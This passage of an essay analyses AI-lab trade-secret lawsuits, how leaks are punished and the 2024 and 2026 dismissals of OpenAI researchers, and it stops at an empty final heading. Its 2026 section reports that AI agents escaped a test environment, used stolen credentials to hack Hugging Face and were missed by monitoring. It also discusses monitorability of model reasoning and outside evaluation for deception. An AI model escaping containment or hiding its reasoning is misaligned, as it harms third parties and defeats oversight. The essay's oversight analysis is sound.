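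xAI's revised complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed that version on 15 June 2026, this time without permission to try again. In a passage quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026), she called discussion of previous work "a routine part of the hiring process", which did not by itself suggest that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets. A contrary ruling could have made employers liable whenever they asked candidates about their past work, she wrote, according to Stempel (2026), in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*.

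xAI's early success against Li had also weakened its case against OpenAI. Because the court order kept him from starting work there, xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had used what he allegedly took.

### Apple and OpenAI

Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract*, filed against OpenAI on 10 July 2026, contains an unusually detailed account of a leak investigation. The suit is about consumer devices, not methods for training models, and no court has ruled on whether Apple's account is true.

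Chang Liu, an electrical engineer, left Apple for OpenAI on 22 January 2026. Apple says he ignored its requests to arrange an exit interview, sign a confidentiality reminder and confirm that he had returned his devices. In February, Apple wrote to ask OpenAI what precautions it was taking with Apple's information. Apple says it got no answer.

Apple continued investigating. It says Liu had kept a work laptop, found that a bug still let him into Apple's network storage, and downloaded dozens of confidential files from it while working for OpenAI. Investigators also found messages on the work laptop of a colleague he was recruiting. Apple says he joked in them about his access, coached her on copying files without attracting the security team's attention, and told her to use a separate messaging app.

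Apple also accuses Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer and a former Apple vice president, of telling job candidates to bring "actual parts" from Apple to interviews. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reported that by August Apple suspected at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information. More than 400 former Apple staff work at OpenAI, but hiring them was legal. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026), said OpenAI would have a problem if they had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

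OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in August. It argued that Apple had shown neither a protectable trade secret nor a plausible case of misappropriation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026).

On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered the defendants to hand over some evidence early. The order covers device copies that their experts had already made, written guides for interviewing Apple candidates, and Liu's conversations with his former colleague on the messaging app LINE since January. Davila refused a demand for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries for consumer devices. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) also describes a dispute between the two sides' experts. Apple's expert concluded that Liu had used a trade-secret file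 in March, while the defendants' expert found no evidence that he had used one with any AI platform. Both could be right, because Liu could have used the file without an AI platform.

Later in October, OpenAI promised not to use the information Apple claims as trade secrets, after Davila said he was "highly likely" to forbid its use. On 27 November, OpenAI withdrew its motion to dismiss and countersued, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over alleged trade secret theft*. OpenAI alleges that a man who returned to Apple in June after six months at OpenAI sent himself dozens of documents about a prototype, then presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple staff. Apple called the countersuit an attempt to distract from Apple's own case, which was continuing in early December.

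OpenAI also claims that Apple encourages staff to mix work files with their personal iCloud accounts, which lets Apple accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*). Apple replies that its case concerns deliberate theft, not files that people kept by accident. If OpenAI is right, finding Apple's files in a former employee's account would be weak evidence of intent, but the practice would not explain downloads made weeks after the person had left.

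### The problem of proving a conversation

In all these cases the company had a record to work from, such as a published memo, a server log, a copied file or a message on a work laptop. A remark to a friend at a rival lab usually leaves no such record.

Suppose Ana tells Ben over dinner that a longer warm-up fixes an unstable training run. Months later his lab releases a model that seems surprisingly cheap to train, and her lab becomes suspicious. To win a trade-secret case against his lab, her lab would have to prove both that she told Ben and that his lab used what he heard. Ben's colleagues can say, perhaps truthfully, that they tried a longer warm-up because it is an obvious thing to try.

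Courts sometimes infer that a company used a rival's trade secrets from how quickly it caught up. In a 2019 case that Beck Reed Riden describes, the self-driving car company WeRide accused former executives of copying its code for a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide demonstrated driving abilities that WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed independently in that time. The judge granted a preliminary injunction. That argument would be harder to make about language models, because labs frequently release more capable ones and even their developers can't fully explain what produced a particular ability.

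A lawsuit can force people to describe their conversations under oath, and Davila has allowed Apple to question Liu, Tan and the former colleague. But a company usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first, which requires alleging specific facts about what the other side did. xAI knew that Li had given OpenAI a presentation but couldn't plausibly allege that OpenAI had sought secrets from him. Apple can cite written instructions for candidates and messages on its own devices.

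An employer could dismiss Ana without proving any of this in court. It would still need a reason to suspect her, which probably means that Ben, another guest or Ana herself reported the remark.

A recent criminal case about secretly recording conversations depends largely on physical evidence. In October 2026 the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge against an OpenAI engineer for using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had found a recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors cite the device, a similar one found in a bag with the engineer's wallet, and camera footage of him near the room. He is presumed innocent, and his lawyers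 have asked the public to withhold judgment.

### Whether punishment deters leaks

The case for visible punishment is that staff stop taking a rule seriously if they never see the company enforce it. People will remember 20 colleagues losing their jobs better than a warning in a training course. The leaked Meta memo is poor evidence against this, since one person is enough to leak a memo and nobody can count the employees who read the warning and kept quiet.

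Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the penalty. Punishment should therefore deter copying files much better than talking, which is harder to detect. Suppose a company catches half of those who copy files and one in a thousand of those who say too much at dinner. To deter someone who weighed only the expected penalty equally from both, the punishment for talking would have to be 500 times as severe. Most people don't calculate like this, and a researcher who has just watched a colleague lose her job may become more careful in general, including in conversation. But many spoken leaks are accidental, and fear of punishment can't do much to prevent disclosures that the speaker doesn't notice.

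Critics can argue that punishment moves conversations to places the company can't see, but the lawsuits are only weak evidence of this. Apple says in its case that Liu moved his chats to a private messaging app, and xAI complained in its own that an OpenAI recruiter contacted its staff on Signal, an encrypted app. Plenty of people use such apps anyway, and anyone arranging to leave a job has an ordinary reason for privacy.

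A more serious objection is that punishment may silence the wrong people. A researcher who believes she is allowed to consult an outside expert may send the document from her work account under her own name, which makes her much easier to catch than someone who plans to sell a secret and takes care to leave no trace. OpenAI's dismissals of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and of three safety researchers in 2026 both concerned dealings with outsiders that the researchers considered normal. Colleagues who see such a case and can't tell what the offence was may stop consulting outsiders even when the policy allows it. A company could reduce this effect by telling staff what the person did and which rule they broke, without naming them.

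Meta reported dismissing 20 people, but that figure doesn't show whether leaking then fell. Comparing the number of leaks detected before and after a crackdown wouldn't show this either, because a company that investigates harder will find more leaks even if staff are leaking less. Press stories based on internal documents are a better measure because outsiders can count them, but their number also depends on how much news the company makes.

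A lab could learn more about the effects of a new penalty by introducing it in some offices before others and surveying staff anonymously in both groups. It would have to ask whether they had kept a safety concern to themselves for fear of punishment, and whether they had said too much to a friend. The survey would probably undercount disclosures to friends, because people often don't realise they have given something away.

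## The 2024 dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It said it was not clear what they had leaked. It also noted that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, the previous November. Altman had rejoined the board in March, and the firings were among the first staffing changes to surface since then. The timing alone doesn't establish a purge, though a reader could easily suspect one.

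On 12 April, Hemmadi (2024) noted in *OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* that OpenAI did not immediately respond when a Canadian news site asked about the story. Silicon UK, also relaying The Information, added that the dismissals followed an internal investigation. The early reports did not establish what had prompted the investigation or who had received the information. Gizmodo's later profile, *Leopold Aschenbrenner & Pavel Izmailov*, says, citing The Information, that both men allegedly leaked to journalists. That differs from the reason Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him, which involved outside researchers.

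Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Neither he nor OpenAI seems to have said publicly what he allegedly leaked. His web page lists his work on OpenAI's o1 models, a short stint at xAI, research at Anthropic and a post at New York University from autumn 2025, but doesn't mention the dismissal. The fact that two rival labs hired him doesn't show whether the allegation was true. Aschenbrenner's defence doesn't explain Izmailov's case either, because it concerns a document that only Aschenbrenner says he wrote and shared.

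### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner gave his side in a June 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, who introduced him as a friend. This account is entirely his own version of events, which Patel transcribed in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

He joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on its "superalignment" team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. That year he wrote an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or important algorithmic secrets. He showed it to a few colleagues and a couple of leaders, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. The board apparently pressed the leadership about security. The leadership was very unhappy with him, and he received a formal warning. He says someone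 from human resources told him it was racist and unconstructive to worry about Chinese espionage.

He also spent a day in 2023 writing a separate document of ideas about the preparedness, safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He checked it for anything sensitive, removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and then shared it as a Google Doc from his work account with three outside researchers for feedback. It still contained a link to internal slides, but the researchers couldn't open them.

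In spring 2024 a lawyer took him aside for a conversation that soon became adversarial. The lawyer asked what he thought about AI progress, how secure AGI should be and whether the government should be involved. The lawyer also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had been doing during the board crisis the previous November, when he was one of the few employees who didn't sign a letter calling on the board to resign. The company talked to some of his colleagues, searched his digital records, found the shared document and fired him.

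OpenAI told staff that he had been leaking. He says that when he and others asked what was confidential in the document, the company pointed to one line about "planning for AGI by 2027-2028" and not setting timelines for preparedness. The company also accused him of being unforthcoming because he hadn't initially remembered who had received the document. It objected to his telling outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

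Aschenbrenner was just short of the date when his first shares would vest. OpenAI offered him the equity anyway, worth nearly $1 million, if he signed an exit agreement, and he refused.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not answer Transformer's request for comment on the interview but did reply to Business Insider. According to NDTV, a spokesperson said the issues he raised internally and with the board were not the reasons for his dismissal. The company gave a longer answer in July to The New York Times, whose story also ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

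| Point | Aschenbrenner | OpenAI's statements |
|---|---|---|
| The security memo | It turned a warning into a dismissal | His concerns "did not lead to his separation" |
| OpenAI's security | Far too weak against foreign theft | Disagrees with how he described it |
| The security incident | It led him to send the memo to board members | Dealt with, and reported to the board, before he joined |
| The shared document | Ordinary feedback, with sensitive details removed | No detailed reply |
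| Questions about loyalty | A lawyer asked them before the dismissal | No reply |

The two sides may be talking about different incidents. The Times described a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees about the breach that April. But Aschenbrenner says his incident happened a few weeks after he wrote the memo, so he must already have been working there. A footnote to Patel's transcript says an item previously linked at that point was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant, but it doesn't identify the right one. Aschenbrenner has the order of events wrong if he was referring to the breach the Times described. If he was referring to a later one, OpenAI's statement that the board already knew about the earlier breach doesn't answer him.

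In its statements, OpenAI denies that his concerns caused the dismissal, but it doesn't identify the confidential information or explain the lawyer's questions. This silence isn't an admission, since a company has good reasons not to discuss a former employee's conduct in public. But it leaves outsiders with his detailed account and only a brief denial from OpenAI.

### Was the information already public?

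Aschenbrenner argues that the line about 2027-2028 revealed nothing new because OpenAI had already announced a similar timetable. In July 2023 it had created the superalignment team with the public aim of solving the problem within four years, as Hetzner (2024) reported in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. That put the target date at July 2027. Aschenbrenner says he wrote the document a couple of months after the announcement, so anyone who had read the announcement could have guessed roughly when OpenAI thought it might need the solution.

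A deadline for safety research isn't quite the same as a company plan for AGI, because a cautious lab might want to solve the problem years before it expected to need the answer. If an employee writes in a document that the company is planning for AGI by a certain date, readers learn that the date is more than a precaution. This gives them a little new information, for the same reason that an employee's ranking of an unreleased model means more than an outsider's.

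Transformer quotes only the first half of the disputed line. The second half, about not setting timelines for preparedness, seems harder to find in the public announcement. If it meant that OpenAI expected AGI within a few years but had no timetable for getting ready, it would reflect badly on the company's internal planning. That information would be useful to outside safety researchers but of little use to a rival trying to train a better model. Without the surrounding text, it's impossible to tell whether Aschenbrenner was describing the company's plans or proposing his own.

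He said that Altman talked publicly about such timelines all the time. He also thought that Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with Sutskever, had mentioned the planning horizon on a podcast a couple of weeks before the interview. Altman's remarks would help his case if they predated the document, but Leike's came too late to show what was public in 2023.

Neither side has published the document. He removed the reference to the cluster, which suggests that he was trying to protect secrets, but it also means that he decided for himself what was secret. Even if most of the content was harmless, the file could still have been confidential under a contract as broad as Google's. From the available evidence, the line OpenAI reportedly identified looks like a very minor disclosure. It is unclear whether it broke OpenAI's rules, which the company has not published.

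### Was sharing drafts with outsiders normal?

Aschenbrenner says staff shared safety ideas with outside researchers "all the time". He says he has since told a few dozen former colleagues about the dismissal, and that all of them thought it was insane. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, treats this as confirmation that such conversations were within OpenAI's norms. The transcript doesn't establish that, because the colleagues were reacting to Aschenbrenner's own account, and people can think a punishment absurd even if they know the conduct was against the rules.

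Joshua Achiam, a colleague who stayed at OpenAI, wrote in June 2024 that lab staff had always been free to worry publicly about AGI, and that leaders had supported it. He said there was "just one red line", against sharing confidential information. This is some independent evidence, because Achiam was objecting to an open letter that asked for more freedom to warn the public, not commenting on Aschenbrenner, and had no obvious reason to help either side in this dispute. His account makes it more plausible that a safety researcher would see no problem with asking outsiders for comments. But he didn't say whether staff could share an internal planning document with the sensitive parts removed, which is what the two sides disagree about.

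The norm may also have changed between the sharing and the dismissal. The document was more than six months old when OpenAI found it, and the board crisis had happened in the meantime. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, later described a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying teams had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. He was talking about publication, not private feedback, and he is another critic who left. Still, if OpenAI was becoming stricter, something that nobody questioned in autumn 2023 could have looked like misconduct the next spring.

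In that case, Aschenbrenner could have been right about the norm when he shared the document, and OpenAI's investigators could have been sincere about it when they found the document. That wouldn't make the punishment fair, because an employer that wants to end a tolerated practice can announce the change and enforce it from then on.

Better evidence must exist, because Google keeps a record of which documents people share outside their organisation. OpenAI could probably have used it to count how many of its safety staff shared similar drafts in 2023 and check what happened to them. If dozens had and only Aschenbrenner lost his job, it would be hard to argue that he was dismissed only for sharing his. If almost nobody else had, his claim that such sharing was normal would be doubtful.

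### Was the board memo a cause?

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI contradict each other most directly on the most serious part of the dispute, which is whether his memo contributed to his firing. He says OpenAI told him that the warning he had received over the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning". OpenAI says the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

Both statements could be true. Suppose a company normally gives a warning for a first offence and dismisses people for a second. It finds the shared document, sees an earlier warning on the employee's file and fires him. He would have kept his job if either the document or the earlier warning had been missing. OpenAI could then say that the leak led to the dismissal, while Aschenbrenner could say that the memo did, because it had led to the earlier warning.

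On this reading the leak was a real part of the decision, not just a pretext. But the dismissal is only as fair as the first warning. If OpenAI had warned Aschenbrenner for sending a security memo to directors, whose job includes overseeing management, it was counting a legitimate act as his first offence. In the interview, Patel offered the company's best defence, which is that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the chain of command, but found it odd to treat the board as an outsider. Companies do sometimes want staff to raise problems with managers before directors, but Aschenbrenner had already shown this memo to members of the leadership.

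Mowshowitz goes further and concludes that, if Aschenbrenner's account is true and complete, the leak was "at best a pretext". The order of events in that account gives this some support. The questions about loyalty came before the company found the document, so the document can't have started the investigation. If the company began with the person and then looked for an offence, one would expect it to find something minor and several months old.

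However, he doesn't explain why the investigation started. A company looking into some other leak would also question several people and search their records, and it might come across an unrelated document. Questions about the board crisis would be reasonable if investigators were trying to learn who had talked about it, but much less reasonable if they were testing political loyalty. Izmailov's reported dismissal at about the same time doesn't favor either explanation, since nobody has said publicly what the case against him was.

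Another possible explanation is that managers were tired of Aschenbrenner. A company can have a valid complaint about a document and still act on it mainly because it already wants the employee to leave. Aschenbrenner admits that he irritated people and was probably annoying about security. A current OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2025) that he was never afraid to annoy senior staff "to a degree I found alarming". But Aschenbrenner says OpenAI had promoted him only a few months earlier, with praise from Sutskever, and that he would have accepted being told that they no longer agreed and should part ways.

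The distinction between the memo and the document also matters legally. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, who wrote after OpenAI's 2026 dismissals that California generally protects whistleblowers who disclose information to the government or inside their company, but not to private third parties. A memo to directors is an internal disclosure, so it has a better claim to protection than a draft sent to three outsiders, though the law has other conditions. OpenAI therefore had a legal reason to base the dismissal on the document. That is a reason to check the official explanation carefully, but it doesn't show the explanation is false, because an employer with an honest case would give the same one.

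The written warning, the notes of the final meeting and a dated record of why the investigation began would answer most of these questions. Aschenbrenner's account is specific enough that such records could prove it wrong, which counts slightly in its favour. But he was launching an essay series and an investment firm at the time, and had an interest in appearing to have lost his job for being right about security.

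### Feedback and leaking

After his dismissal, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund in June 2024 and named it after his essay series. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* that the fund's assets later passed $20 billion, but that falling AI stocks and heavy borrowing forced it to sell nearly all its listed shares in July 2026. It was investing again by August but still lost 65% in the third quarter, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

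His former colleagues had less information. OpenAI had told them that he was fired for leaking and, when pressed, had reportedly produced one line from a planning document. They could learn from this that asking for feedback is no defence, even if the recipients are trusted researchers and the sender has removed what he thinks is sensitive, but not which drafts were still safe to send. Those who believed his account of the memo might also have concluded that taking a concern to the board was risky. OpenAI and its staff were arguing about working norms again in 2026.

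Two people also told Fortune that they had overheard Aschenbrenner at a holiday party telling Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. There is no record of this, and Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny it. Fortune says the alleged disclosure was unrelated to the dismissal. If he did share the number, it would have been a more obvious breach than sharing a rough date for AGI.

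Staff who want outside advice can reduce the risk by changing what they ask. Suppose Ana has drafted a plan for protecting her lab's models and wants a professor's opinion. Even with the chip numbers removed, the plan would show what her lab expects and where it is unprepared. She could instead ask, "If a lab expected AGI in three years, what should it secure first?" The professor could give useful general advice without learning whether her lab expects this, but he couldn't identify flaws in the actual plan. For that, she needs permission to share the draft from someone at the lab with the authority to give it, preferably in writing and before she sends it.

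## The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI over contact with outside evaluators

Requiring permission before sending a document is reasonable for an employee who occasionally wants outside advice, but much harder to follow for someone whose job is to talk to outsiders. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 had work of that kind. Tomek Korbak was the company's technical contact for METR during an investigation, and Mikita Balesni was working on safety commitments between AI companies. The third, Jasmine Wang, co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

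The investigation concerned an incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A group of its AI agents got out of a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, to get information for a task (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI gave the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research six days to investigate the incident. METR released a detailed report in late August, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October.

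### What OpenAI has alleged

OpenAI said on the first day that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and that its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On 9 October, after the researchers published an open letter, the company posted that they had violated "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) also quotes the phrase "significant breach of trust" from that post. OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out".

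OpenAI did not identify the information, the recipient or the rule in any of these statements. The Journal reported that the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. That could describe Korbak and Balesni, but Wang says OpenAI dismissed her over an executive's email. The company's statement to the Journal could cover all three, since it mentioned policies on both "accessing and handling" information.

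NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling "went beyond" their work with an outside evaluation group. The quoted words are NPR's paraphrase. If they are accurate, the work with evaluators was probably part of the complaint. But when OpenAI spoke to Forlini, it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

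According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Even if Bloomberg was right, the subject matter doesn't show whether the sharing was improper, because an investigator would want this information as much as a thief would. An investigator can hardly explain how agents escaped from a testing ground without learning how the company had built it.

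OpenAI has a decent reason to withhold the details, since describing the information might disclose it again. But it named the three in a public post and accused them of a breach of trust, without saying anything specific enough for them to rebut. Balesni invited OpenAI to put its concerns to them directly and predicted that it wouldn't, because the firing was "pretextual".

### Korbak and METR

The researchers addressed their letter of 8 October to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The letter describes each case separately.

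Korbak says he was called into a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, where he learned that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, and that nobody gave him an example, a date or anything in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter also says that the investigation was unprecedented and that outside investigators would not have trusted the company without close communication.

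Because of Korbak's job description, OpenAI would need to cite some particular thing he said or sent to make a case against him, whereas against most employees it could cite the contact itself. The job description doesn't prove that everything he told METR was allowed, since even a press officer, whose job is to talk to journalists, can tell them something she shouldn't.

METR could help settle this, since it presumably still has his messages, but it declined to comment to NPR. It probably has its own confidentiality duties, and it depends on OpenAI for access, so its silence isn't evidence for either side.

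### Balesni and the talks between companies

Balesni helped found Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. He was also involved in the Hugging Face investigation, but the letter's defence of him is mainly about his work to preserve "monitorability", the ability to catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. He wanted companies to commit jointly to preserving it. According to Korbak and colleagues, he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, checked in with his managers, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He says OpenAI told him on his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

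Such talks are risky even when everyone means well, because companies can't agree to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning without describing those designs. Suppose someone proposes a limit on how much a model may compute before it writes anything. If one lab's negotiator accepts at once and another asks for a week to consult colleagues, both have hinted at what their companies are building.

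Senior people at OpenAI may have supported the project without approving any particular document. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that Balesni checked in with his managers, but they don't say whether the managers read what he was about to send. If they did, OpenAI can't fairly blame him alone. If they knew only that talks were under way, he was deciding for himself what was sensitive, and OpenAI could reasonably object to some of his choices even if he made them carefully.

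### Wang and the executive's inbox

Wang says her case didn't involve outsiders. By her account, OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT didn't, and she couldn't log out herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without showing whom each was for. She accidentally clicked on a sensitive one, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

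By Wang's account, OpenAI failed to restrict access and then dismissed the employee who reported the problem. Staff who believe her will be slower to report their own accidents, which Conjecture tried to prevent by promising leniency to people who reported mistakes. OpenAI's claim of repeated violations could mean that Wang opened more messages than she says, or that she did something else.

Her account is much easier to check than the other two. A request to an IT department is normally dated, and many email systems can record which messages a user opened. OpenAI's investigators probably know whether there was one click or many.

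According to the letter, Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, and 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition based on the idea. Balesni wrote that the company had fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". Support for slowing down can't explain much of the firings by itself, since hundreds of colleagues had signed the petition, though Wang was more closely identified with the idea than most of them.

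### The leak to The Information and the letter's requests

The three also deny being the source of The Information's September article about a new technique in the Astra model, and say they don't know who was. They argue that they had no reason to leak it, because the article undermined their work on limits that several companies would accept. That is plausible, since executives become warier of talks about such limits when their designs appear in the press. But an outsider could just as easily suppose that someone worried about the technique would want the public to know, so the argument from motive is weak. OpenAI's quoted statements don't accuse them of this leak. Korbak and colleagues were answering rumours, including one about a shared board-level memo that they say nobody had raised with them.

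They end with three requests:

- OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside auditors, and not use the firings as an excuse to end its work with METR or narrow auditors' access.
- It should preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and frontier companies should not go ahead with developments that reduce it further.
- It should publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out how they may work with outside safety organisations.

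OpenAI replied that it agreed. It gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" supported the recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The two sides say they support the same policy but disagree about what three people did under it.

The law may not help the three much over the alleged sharing, since California's whistleblower protection generally doesn't cover disclosures to private third parties. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, but withheld judgement on whether the firings were right. Bullock was writing before the letter appeared, and the analysis doesn't address Wang's account that she disclosed nothing to anyone. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said the company seemed to be firing whistleblowers and promised to send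 it a demand for transparency.

### Rules for people who talk to outsiders

OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the letter says the company was still working out its policies for the investigation while it was under way. Both could be true, because a company can have a clear general rule that staff need approval to share sensitive information but no rule on whether making someone the contact for an investigation counts as approval. An employee in that position can ask about every answer, or use his judgement and hope that nobody objects later. When outsiders have only six days, a single two-day wait for approval uses up a third of their visit.

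The company's published documents don't fill this gap. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) concerns evaluations of frontier models, which a company can plan well in advance, unlike an inquiry into a break-in. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff from retaliation if they raise concerns in good faith, and lists the channels for doing so. A researcher who answers an evaluator's questions isn't raising a concern, so the promise probably doesn't cover him.

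A better rule could be short. Suppose Ana's lab asks her to help an evaluator find out how an agent escaped a test environment. The lab should first name her, a deputy and the people they may talk to, so that nobody can later treat the contact itself as an offence. Then it should sort the likely topics before the first call. Ana might be free to discuss the agent's logs and the order of events, need approval to describe the lab's security systems, and have to keep quiet about training methods unrelated to the escape.

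She should also keep a written log of who took part in each call, what they discussed and which files she sent. This takes a few minutes after each call, and it protects her if she is falsely accused months later. It also protects the lab against a false denial. The log will miss any disclosure she didn't notice making, but the lab would no longer have to reconstruct the whole relationship from people's memories.

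At some point the list of topics won't cover a question, because an investigation is meant to find things nobody expected. Suppose that on the second day the evaluator asks why the monitoring system missed the agent, and the true answer would expose a weakness the lab hasn't fixed yet. Ana then needs someone who can decide within an hour or two whether she may give that answer. This person needs a stand-in at weekends and shouldn't run the team that the answer would embarrass. The approver or another colleague should also read any document from which Ana has removed secrets, because the person who wrote it will find it hard to see what a stranger could infer from the rest. Having a second reader also means that the lab shares responsibility for the decision with Ana.

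Korbak and colleagues want staff to work with outsiders in "high-trust, high-bandwidth ways", but people who have to log their conversations will probably say less in them. A security team could also object that any topic cleared in advance will turn out to include something it would have held back. Those drawbacks seem acceptable if the alternative is that staff learn the rule only when they are dismissed. But an employee who wants to tell the evaluator that her own managers are hiding something needs a route those managers don't control, and no log or approver gives her one.

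### The terms for embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, whose staff will work inside OpenAI as "embedded assessors". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the approved list.

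Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that a monitoring tool was off for a week. Apollo can look for a gap in the records it has access to, or ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If Apollo can't access the relevant records and OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said.

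This arrangement has some merit. Engineers misremember things, and they may talk more freely if a stray remark can't go straight into a public report. It also gives approved staff a list with their names on it, which Korbak seems to have lacked. But it is worse for everyone else, because an employee who wants to talk privately with an assessor has to assume that the company will hear about it. After October, not many will want to try.

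Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter visit, lasting six weeks from early December, to review how OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings and can hear disputes. Transluce takes no payment, and writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

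Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but thought they fell short of Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm answer, EconoTimes reported on 4 December in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Anthropic had by then granted METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026), so closer access than OpenAI has offered is possible.

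Korbak and colleagues had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut METR off. That didn't happen, and METR is due to examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The dismissals also can't explain every condition. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors on 22 September, more than a week before the dismissals became public, and these included time to fix problems before publication. The dismissals are more likely to have led to the list of approved employees. A company that has just accused its staff of mishandling information has an obvious reason to want such a list, though OpenAI might have wanted one anyway.

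### How the case differs from 2024

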